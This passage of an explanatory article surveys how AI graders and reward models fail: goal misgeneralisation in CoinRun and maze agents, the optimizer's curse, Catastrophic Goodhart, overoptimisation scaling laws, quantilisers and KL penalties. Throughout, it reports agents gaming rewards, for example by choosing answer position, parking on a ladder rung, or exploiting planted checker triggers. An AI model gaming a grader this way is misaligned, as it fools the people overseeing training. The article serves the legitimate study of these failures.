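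The same kind of ambiguity explains both steps. In training, the coin was always by the wall, so the critic had no data that separated the coin from the wall. The agent also never got past the wall, so "go to the wall" and "keep going right" produced the same moves.

They conclude that such differences could make an actor misgeneralise even when its critic has learned the true values. They did not test this by giving the actor a correct critic. The actor's training signal also included real rewards, not just the critic's predictions. Still, 114 out of 114 is strong evidence that a policy can end up with a different criterion from the grader that helped train it.

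### How far the result holds up

The 2% figure does not hold in other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three simple maze games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the real goal required different behaviour. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. In this game and one other, agents given ordinary training followed the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third, they stopped following it at about 1%.

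They also proved that the failure can occur when the cheese is away from the corner in only a small share of levels. Suppose the best possible result on every level is 1, and an agent that always heads for the corner scores 1 when the cheese is there and 0 otherwise. If the cheese is elsewhere in 2% of levels, that agent averages 0.98. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average can therefore produce an agent that ignores the cheese.

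Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible result on a level and the agent's own. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. In the corner game, this worked with a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed.

But the regret-based methods need an estimate of the best possible result. One way to estimate it was to use the best result the agent had achieved on the level so far. In a game with keys and chests, the agent seldom did well on the levels that mattered, so the estimates were apparently too low and those levels did not look worth practising. The more flexible of the two regret-based methods then did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers gave it the exact best result, it worked in all three games at every non-zero share they tested.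 So fixing the wrong goal depended on accurate grading. It also requires a correct reward on the levels where the goal and the proxy differ, which for the diamond company means having someone who can recognise a photograph.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked which goals agents learn when their training is consistent with several. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target object and others with a second target in a later stage of training. They then gave each agent pairs of objects to choose between. Training had not required such choices, but the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Scores for the objects, fitted to some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted for 89.7% of the remaining pairs which object the agent would reach more often.

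Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but colour had more influence in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. There, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of cases. Nobody has a general rule for predicting which proxy an agent will follow.

Brown and Young do have an equation for how the preferences develop, and it gives the closest link between agents and graders. They model an agent's behaviour with a set of weights w on the features of objects. In the simplest case, where all features are equally easy to learn, training on a target with features φ changes the starting weights w₀ to

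w = w₀ + [(v − φ·w₀) / ‖φ‖²] φ

where v is the value that the target has at the end of training. This is exactly what happened to the two-feature grader. Put in φ = (1, 3), v = s and starting weights of zero, and the result is (s/10, 3s/10), the same weights that gave a photograph 0.9s.

The equation also explains why the effects of earlier training persist. Each stage changes the weights only along the features of its own target, so the rest of w₀ stays the same. In the mazes, agents still valued features of their first target after training on a second target that lacked them, much as reward models built on Gemma and Llama kept some of their base models' preferences. A version of the equation that allows for some features being easier to learn, with one set of 57 constants, predicted the choices of 298 agents better than the alternatives the researchers tried, including one that ignored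 every stage of training except the last. These results come from small mazes, and nobody has shown that the equation describes a large language model.

Language models make similar mistakes. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), option A was the correct answer to every training question, and the models learned to choose by position. Further training on unbiased questions undid this unevenly. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents rewarded only for their final answers learn to call tools in response to irrelevant cues.

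One mistake, treating a means as an end, has appeared on both sides. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, each of which used up a key, in settings with twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a milder form in a language model agent. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door, but did slightly worse when there was a key and no door. The suggested reason is that the model's training data associate keys with progress in games.

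In the grader's version, the error is in the reward model. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge for a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The reward model gave reward for reaching the top rung, although real points were only likely to follow, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. Someone watching the key collector and the ladder climber would see much the same failure, but only the ladder climber was earning the reward it had been trained on.

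### The argument over the picture of diamonds

In 2022, researchers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, debated whether wrong graders and wrong values are different problems. Alex Turner had argued against building an agent that aims for a high score from a grader, and preferred one that itself values diamonds. Rohin Shah, who helped develop the broader definition of goal misgeneralisation, replied that developers would have to instil that value through training, which could go wrong in the same way.

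Turner answered that values do not have to be perfect. In some situations, an agent might stop adjusting its plans towards more diamonds, but it could still make plenty in others.

Shah accepted that losing one small part of a value need not ruin it, but thought the danger was that training would instil a value for the wrong thing, such as pictures of diamonds. Suppose the agent tries a plan that produces a picture of diamonds, and the overseer mistakes the picture for real diamonds and rewards the agent. The reward strengthens whatever led to the plan, so the agent comes to value pictures of diamonds. If the overseer were instead labelling plans to train a grader, the same failure to tell the picture from real diamonds would teach the grader to give high scores to plans that produce pictures.

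That is a case of wrong feedback, so it isn't goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. Shah's second example is closer to it. The overseer rewards an agent for thinking about how to make pretty, transparent rocks. This thought does lead to diamonds, so the reward is correct. Later, when the agent has more power and more options, it fills the universe with clear quartz.

Turner's follow-up post, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, argues that an agent uses its values to steer its thinking and does not search for inputs that would trick them. But an agent that values pictures will use all its ability to get pictures. Turner's argument is about how an agent acts on the values it already has. It doesn't explain how training would produce a value for diamonds instead of pictures.

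Another participant, cfoster0, in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, thought that the two were mixing up different questions. One is how the agent's thinking should work, for example whether it should have an actor that tries to get the highest score from a grader or should simply value diamonds. The other is how to get training to produce the intended kind of thinking. Turner's post was about the first question and the picture is about the second, which developers face whichever design they choose. Training may produce a different grader or a different value from the one they wanted.

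cfoster0 took this as a point against agents that aim at a grader's scores, since they have the shared training problem and a problem of their own as well. Shah agreed that the post addressed only the first question, but held that a fair comparison has to include both. Elsewhere in the exchange, Shah doubted that two sources of error are necessarily worse than one, because it depends on how large each error is.

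There was therefore little disagreement left on the narrower question of whether training can corrupt a value as it corrupts a grader. The comparison also shows that the overseer's judgement is needed during training. As Shah pointed out, someone has to catch the pictures of diamonds then to get an agent that really values diamonds. Once the agent does, nobody has to check each of its plans for pictures.

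### When better prediction makes things worse

In some agents, the goal and the grader are the same component. PlaNet, for example, plans with separate learned models, one that predicts what will follow from an action and another that predicts the reward in the resulting situation. It generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines the best sequences. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses PlaNet to illustrate what it could mean for an agent to have an internal goal. If the reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, those outcomes are the agent's goals.

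Ngo and colleagues point out that improving such an agent can make its behaviour worse. If the reward model is systematically biased, an agent that better predicts the consequences of its actions will plan more competently towards the wrong goal, even though better predictions normally reduce failures of capability.

Suppose the two-feature grader is the agent's reward model. It gives a score of s to real diamonds on camera, 0.9s to a photograph and 0 to an empty room. Renting the press produces diamonds four times in five, so that plan's expected score is 0.8s. At first, the agent's model of the world wrongly predicts that a photograph will register on the camera only half the time. The photograph plan then scores 0.45s, and the agent rents the press. After more training, the model correctly predicts that the photograph will always register. That plan now scores 0.9s, so the agent chooses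 it. The grader hasn't changed and the agent's predictions have improved, but the chance of getting any diamonds has fallen from 80% to zero.

This is an argument about how such agents work, and Ngo and colleagues report no experiment that measures the effect. It still gives developers a reason not to assume that every improvement in an agent's abilities makes the agent safer.

### What a separate grader changes

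A separate grader is easier to examine than an agent's values. Developers can give it a plan that uses a photograph and another that grows real diamonds in an unlit vault, and compare the scores before anyone carries out either plan. Langosco and colleagues could test the CoinRun critic by showing it images, but they had to alter the game and watch the actor play to find out what it was pursuing. Brown and Young ran 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects, or 27,600 mazes per agent, to measure preferences that a grader would have provided as a list of scores.

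Somebody still has to think of testing the grader on photographs. But if the test reveals a fault, the company knows the fault is in the grader and can correct it without having to guess whether the policy learned the wrong thing from a good reward.

Using a separate grader also adds a second source of error. The grader may learn the wrong thing from the labels, and the policy may then learn the wrong thing from the grader, as the CoinRun actor apparently did when it ran through the wall. The policy may also turn out better than its grader. If the grader scores photographs too highly but the actor never proposes one during training, the grader never reinforces that behavior. Because the policy can be better or worse than its grader, a good result from testing the grader alone doesn't guarantee that the policy it trained is good.

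## What happens when plans are chosen by a slightly wrong grader?

Picking the highest-scoring plan selects for both real value and grading errors in the plan's favour. A grader can therefore be right on average about every plan and still overrate the one that wins. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, after *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which showed it for decision-makers who rank options by estimated value.

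### The optimiser's curse in numbers

Suppose three plans for making diamonds are all worth 0, and each score has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85. With thirty such plans, it averages about 2. The grader has no bias, but the company acts only on the plan with the highest score, and that score is too high on average.

Real plans differ in value, so a high score is also some evidence of quality. Let V be a plan's true value and X the grader's error, so the score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal averages 3.24, so the highest score among 1,000 plans averages 3.24 × √2 = 4.58.

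Value and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each supplies half of it. The winning plan's expected true value is therefore 2.29. If the two have different spreads, the real share of the score is

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The company will be disappointed by 2.29 points, but it still has a far better plan than one picked at random, which would be worth 0 on average. A perfect grader would have found a plan worth 3.24.

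Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which here multiplies each score by the real share. If the error variance is the same for all plans, this corrects the company's expectations without changing its choice. The choice can change when some plans are harder to grade than others. Suppose a familiar plan scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25, and a novel one scores 3.0 with an error variance of 3. The corrected scores are 1.6 and 0.75, so the company picks the familiar plan. But the correction requires knowing how large the errors are, and a learned grader's errors are hardest to estimate on plans unlike its training data.

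### When errors have heavy tails

The half-and-half split depends on the shape of the error distribution. If value and error are both normal, a score of 20 is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to come from a value of 10 and an error of 10 as from a value of 0 and an error of 20, because one very large number is far rarer than two moderately large ones. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the values are not, a plan with a huge score is usually an ordinary plan with a large grading error.

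The errors in the table's last column have the same mean and variance but come from a rescaled Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails.

| Candidates | Winning score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
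| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

With the heavy-tailed errors, a plan with a high score u has an expected true value of about 4/u, so beyond some point a higher score means a lower expected true value. The highest-scoring of a million plans scores about 81 on average, but its expected true value is hardly higher than a random plan's.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. Suppose the company accepts any plan that scores above a threshold t, and keeps raising t. The first theorem assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean, that X has a heavy tail of a well-behaved kind called subexponential, and that V's tail is lighter than X's by a factor of tᵖ for some p above 1. The average true value of the accepted plans then falls back to the average of all plans. The title's "catastrophic" refers to this complete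 loss of benefit, not to a disaster. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.)

In the second theorem, V and X are again independent, but the probability of a large error falls faster than any exponential as the size of the error increases, and V has no upper limit. The average true value then grows without limit as t rises.

Independence means that knowing a plan's true value would not help predict the grader's error on it. The photograph of diamonds breaks this assumption, because its large error comes with a true value of zero. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post on the same mathematics, explains that independence was assumed anyway because earlier work had covered conflicting goals, and the interesting finding was that selection can fail even without conflict.

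The optimistic theorem can fail without the assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value V is a standard normal and the errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, but zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the true value of the accepted plans does not grow without limit, because very high scores go mostly to middling plans with large positive errors. The paper prints the limit as 0, but it works out as 1, since selection favours plans at the top of the noisy range.

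They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, but its scores for random token strings were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't show that the errors are independent of quality.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true reward takes a huge number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the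 gold model's score.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the initial policy π₀:

KL = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

where the average is over responses y from the optimised policy. If the policy has not changed, the divergence is 0. If it now produces only responses that used to make up a tenth of its output, each in the same proportion as before, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n it has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates.

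With d = √KL, and with the initial policy's reward set to zero, they found

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and the amount of training data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 candidates.

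In best-of-n, d grows very slowly as n increases. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it takes about 1,400 candidates to reach the peak and about 200 billion to get back to zero. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence to achieve the same effect, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods.

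Independent normal errors would explain the rise but not the fall. In the earlier example, the best use of the score at distance d gives a true value of d and a score of 2d, however large d becomes. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses moving outside the proxy's training data, where its errors are no longer independent noise. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error and quality are related, because light-tailed, independent errors would not produce a fall.

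### What later work confirms and revises

The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, with quality judged by GPT-4, the formula had half the prediction error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat responses as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that M comparisons and a divergence of K nats can't raise the true reward by more than

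σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy knows nothing about the others. More data therefore works like a larger pool to choose from, and the best of a pool improves only with the square root of the logarithm of its size.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the predicted curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain logarithm did nearly as well, at 99.0%, while a curve in √M accounted for 80.3%. Under this rule, doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence. The experiment used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates ideal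 reinforcement learning, so they have yet to test the rule on a policy that was actually trained.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. That finding about policy size looks weaker now. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that it rests on just two sizes, and contrasts it with a later result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

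In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found the opposite in some runs. They trained policies to write stories, using language-model judges that compared two stories at a time, and rated the results with a separate gold judge. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and one with 4 billion peaked around step 320, while two smaller ones were still near their best at the end, around step 460. When the judges gave only a verdict, larger policies did better. Nobody has a general rule for whether a more capable policy exploits a grader sooner.

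All these studies use a model as the gold standard, so they leave out any difference between that model and what people want.

### Low average error does not guarantee a good choice

Developers usually check a grader by its average error on plans like those it was trained on. Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that, however low this error is, there are training distributions for which a policy optimised against the grader can still be very bad.

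Suppose one in every 10,000 plans in the training data uses a photograph. Such a plan is worth 0, but the grader gives it 10. The grader scores every other plan correctly, and the best of them is worth 9. The average error is then 10/10,000, or 0.001, which looks excellent. But a policy that maximises the score will propose the photograph every time, and the company will get 0 instead of 9. This can still happen if the company requires an average error of no more than one in a million, because a grader that makes the same mistake on one plan in every ten million meets that requirement.

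Fluri and colleagues also proved that for any given training distribution, a low enough error does guarantee a good policy. In the example, an average error below 0.0001 would mean the photograph's score was off by less than 1, so the company would choose the plan worth 9. In general, the error on a plan is at most the average error divided by that plan's frequency. This bound is of little use for written plans, because almost any particular plan has a frequency close to zero.

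*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound with the same two ingredients, the grader's error on its training distribution and a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from that distribution. A standard bound of this type is

average error under the policy ≤ √(L × C)

where L is the mean squared error in training and C is the average, over the training plans, of the squared ratio between a plan's new and old probabilities. For the photograph, L is 0.01 and C is 10,000, so the bound is 10, which is exactly the error that the company suffers.

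Raychev and colleagues found that, at every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating. The two kinds of judge had been trained differently, and the gold judge itself gave only verdicts, which may have favoured the verdict-only judges. When a different judge compared some of the resulting stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

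A comparison among the reasoning judges avoids some of these complications. One saved partway through its training, when it was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. (The gold judge rated the policies there too.)

### Using fewer candidates

If the errors grow as the search goes further, the obvious remedy is to search less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a theoretical case for this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that, under natural conditions, a very capable agent pursuing virtually any fixed objective defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. They also argue that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

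For best-of-n, limiting the search means lowering n. With normal errors, dropping from 1,000 candidates to 10 reduces the true value from 2.29 to 1.09, so the company loses more than half the benefit. With heavy-tailed errors, the same change raises the true value from 0.65 to 1.13. The right number of candidates depends on the errors and can't be determined from the grader's scores alone. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by a threshold past which the true reward falls while the grader's score and the divergence keep rising. Finding that threshold requires a second measure of quality.

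Theorists disagree about how good best-of-n can be, partly because they judge it by different standards. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that it can be optimal with the ideal n, but only under strong assumptions about how well the original model covers good responses, and that it leads to reward hacking when n is large. They propose an algorithm that discounts uncertain rewards and does not get worse as n grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate instead. By that measure, a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal under much weaker assumptions, and the earlier alternatives are suboptimal. Best-of-n can still lead to reward hacking, so they propose a variant that provably prevents it.

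A small n is also little protection against a common fault, such as the overrated empty tables.

### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantiliser picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the plans that a company's own engineers would write. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

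A quantiliser never chooses a plan more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. Suppose one in 10,000 of the engineers' plans would ruin the company at a cost of 1,000, which the grader fails to notice. The engineers' average unnoticed loss is 0.1 per plan. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 can raise it to 1 at most, whereas always taking the top-scoring plan could mean losing 1,000 every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states Taylor's guarantee as

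true value ≥ average score of the chosen plans − k/q

where k is the average unnoticed loss under the trusted distribution.

Best-of-n sampling from the same distribution has a similar ceiling. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the n candidates, so it becomes at most n times as likely as before. The quantiliser gets more value under the same ceiling. With normal errors, choosing from the top tenth gives an average true value of 1.24, while choosing the best of 10 gives 1.09.

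The drawback is again the value given up. Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.001 would raise the true value from 1.24 to 2.38, but it would also multiply the ceiling on unnoticed losses by 100. And no choice of q makes it possible to select a plan that no engineer would ever write, even a brilliant one.

The guarantee also depends on the trusted distribution being safe. *When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The guarantee also requires the company to choose among whole plans. If it instead takes the top tenth separately at each of ten steps, a ruinous sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely.

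Carey showed that the direction of the grader's errors also matters. Quantilising gives the best guarantee when the grader can overrate plans by any amount but underrate them only by a limited amount. If the limits are reversed, either copying the demonstrations or maximising the score has a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only copying has any guarantee.

Carey then tried quantilisers in three simple games, training them on a few hundred to a few thousand human demonstrations per game. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward instead of moving forward, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers beat the reinforcement learning agent in all three games. In the robot game, only the quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat an agent that copied the demonstrations, and in the other two games the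 quantilisers did somewhat worse than copying. The guarantee applied only in one of those two, a pinball game. The quantilisers also had to estimate the top fraction from limited samples, which the theory doesn't allow for.

### Penalising distance from a reference policy

The usual protection in RLHF is a penalty on divergence. Training maximises

E[U] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (This β is unrelated to the one in Gao and colleagues' formulas.) The ideal solution multiplies each plan's original probability by exp(U/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example with normal errors, this raises the average true value by 1/β at a divergence of 1/β². Weakening the penalty from β = 1 to β = 0.5 therefore doubles the gain from 1 to 2, and raises the divergence from 1 nat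 to 4.

A divergence penalty can fail completely if the scores have a heavy tail. Suppose one plan in a million has an undeserved score of 10,000. A policy that proposes that plan one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 10, yet its divergence is only 0.006 nats, because it chooses the other 999 plans as before. With normal errors, that much divergence would raise the average score by only 0.15. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small divergence. The result does not require the errors to be independent of the true values. If the true values are light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the reference policy.

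With light-tailed scores, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score, which rules out that failure. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed scores. They searched for strings of tokens with extreme scores and calculated that if Llama 2-chat produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time, the average score would rise by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13 nats.

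Developers can also cap the scores. This is harmless if extreme scores are always mistakes, but otherwise it introduces a new error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to prefer losing a large sum to losing an enormous one.

Even where a penalty works as intended, it may achieve no more than stopping training early would. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

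A strong penalty can also limit how much the policy improves. Raychev and colleagues varied β from 0.1 down to 0.002 in runs with a verdict-only judge. The peak gold rating, on a scale like the one used for chess players, rose from 357 under the strongest penalty to 1,122 under the weakest. The policy still had plenty to learn from the judge in those runs, and the stronger penalties mostly prevented it from doing so.

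## How does a grader become less accurate over a training run?

During training, the policy writes several plans for a request, the grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This changes the policy slightly, so its next plans tend to resemble the grader's training data slightly less. A run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, usually without new human labels.

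### A fixed grader and a moving policy

Let U(y) be the grader's score for plan y, V(y) the score that the plan deserves, and πₜ the policy after t steps. In symbols, the gap is

G(t) = E[U(y) − V(y)], with y drawn from πₜ

Call the error on a single plan X(y) = U(y) − V(y). If the grader is frozen, X(y) stays the same for every plan, but the gap still changes from one step to the next by

G(t+1) − G(t) = Σ [πₜ₊₁(y) − πₜ(y)] X(y)

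where the sum runs over all possible plans. It grows whenever training moves probability towards plans that the grader overrates more.

Suppose the diamond company's policy writes three kinds of plan. The grader correctly gives rough plans 3 points and sound plans 6, but it gives plans that use a photograph 9 points when they deserve 0. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of rough plans by 2, sound plans by 4 and photograph plans by 8, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1.

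| Round | Photograph plans | Average score | Average true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.30 | 3.29 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.98 | 3.87 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 9.3% | 5.29 | 4.45 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 36.1% | 6.85 | 3.59 | 3.25 |
| 8 | 71.4% | 8.11 | 1.69 | 6.43 |

The grader makes the same 9-point mistake throughout. The gap between the score and the true value grows from the first round, but for four rounds the plans still improve on average because sound plans are replacing rough ones. Then photographs start to replace the sound plans, and the true value falls while the score keeps rising. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" only for this later stage, when a judge's bias contributes more and more to the score and the true reward is flat or falling.

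If the rounds are very small, this kind of training changes the two averages at the rates

gap: Var(X) + Cov(X, V)

true value: Var(V) + Cov(X, V)

The covariance, Cov(X, V), is negative when the grader tends to overrate bad plans. If the grader's errors are unrelated to quality, the covariance is zero, and both the gap and the true value rise. The true value starts to fall once the covariance drops below −Var(V). In the example, this happens just after round 4, when worthless, heavily overrated plans have become common.

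The photographs took over because they earned a large bonus and the policy already proposed them occasionally. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that tested both conditions, in which Egashira and colleagues planted faults in the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks. The damage depended on the extra reward a trigger earned, multiplied by how often the model produced the trigger at the start of training. When the checker rewarded wrong answers containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

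The training data does not limit the grader's error on plans that the starting policy would almost never write, a case the diamond example leaves out. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with a task in which each action is a point on a plane. The reward model, a tiny network with four hidden units, ranked pairs of points accurately in the region where the first policy chose them. As the policy moved away, the ranking accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined. Refitting the reward model to the same labels, with more weight on points the new policy was likely to choose, made it accurate there, so the labels already contained the necessary information.

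New requests can further increase the grader's error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* shows that the coefficient multiplying the grader's training error is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in requests and one for the change in responses.

### Research plans graded by a frozen copy

Goel and colleagues observed this in a grader of research plans. They trained a policy, Alibaba's language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, on goals from 6,872 machine-learning papers and used a frozen copy of the model as the grader. In one example from the separate test set, the goal was to improve the documentation that language models use to operate software tools, and one of the ten rubric items required the method to be fully automated.

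The grader judged each item by seven guidelines, which covered whether the plan handled all the criteria, was specific, had no overlooked flaws, justified its rationale, used money and effort efficiently, raised no ethical issues and was consistent. Models small enough to run locally tended to grade too leniently, so the researchers told the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it. This made the grader stricter and brought its judgements closer to those of larger models.

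A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, also graded plans for a separate set of goals, and its scores were not used in the reward. The training grader's overall score rose throughout the run, but Claude's score diverged from it from about step 120. Since the training grader was frozen, the divergence must have come from changes in the plans.

The lists of violated guidelines helped show where the graders disagreed. At first, the plans' most common fault was vagueness, and both graders recorded improvement on it. After about step 140, only the training grader still recorded improvement. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled that grader. On cost and effort efficiency, the training grader's score rose while Claude's fell.

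Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100, before the overall scores diverged. They recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with the original model's for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, and each had 45 minutes per judgement.

| Question | Judgements favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
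| Which would lead to better outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's twice. The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. But the experts found the new plans less feasible, and feasibility includes avoiding unnecessary steps. Goel and colleagues suspect that the grader was poor at rewarding efficiency. If so, the grader was already misjudging one part of its criterion by step 100, while the total still looked good. The experts rated no plans from after step 120, so their ratings can't confirm that the later plans were worse.

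Claude's scores are only a rough substitute for the experts' judgment. A jury of Claude and two other frontier models compared the plans under the experts' instructions, and its majority verdict agreed with the experts' consensus at a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the jury and the experts had each preferred the two compared models' plans equally often, this would mean agreeing about 65% of the time. The divergence at step 120 is therefore better evidence that the two graders had come to score plans differently than that the plans had become less useful to people.

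The main run had no penalty for diverging from the original model. The researchers had tested one by training a smaller, 4-billion-parameter policy against the 30-billion-parameter grader for 200 steps. By Claude's grading, the policy satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training, 23.3% after training with the penalty, and 29.7% after training without it. The penalty apparently held back useful learning, as it did in the story-writing runs of Raychev and colleagues.

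Goel and colleagues read some of the plans to check whether reward hacking explained the gain. They found more specific details and fewer unsupported claims. This is somewhat reassuring, but added detail may also have fooled the grader late in the larger run.

The grader's instructions mattered about as much as the penalty. The small policy reached only 20.9% without the goal-specific rubrics and 19.8% without the general guidelines.

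### The same mistakes, more often

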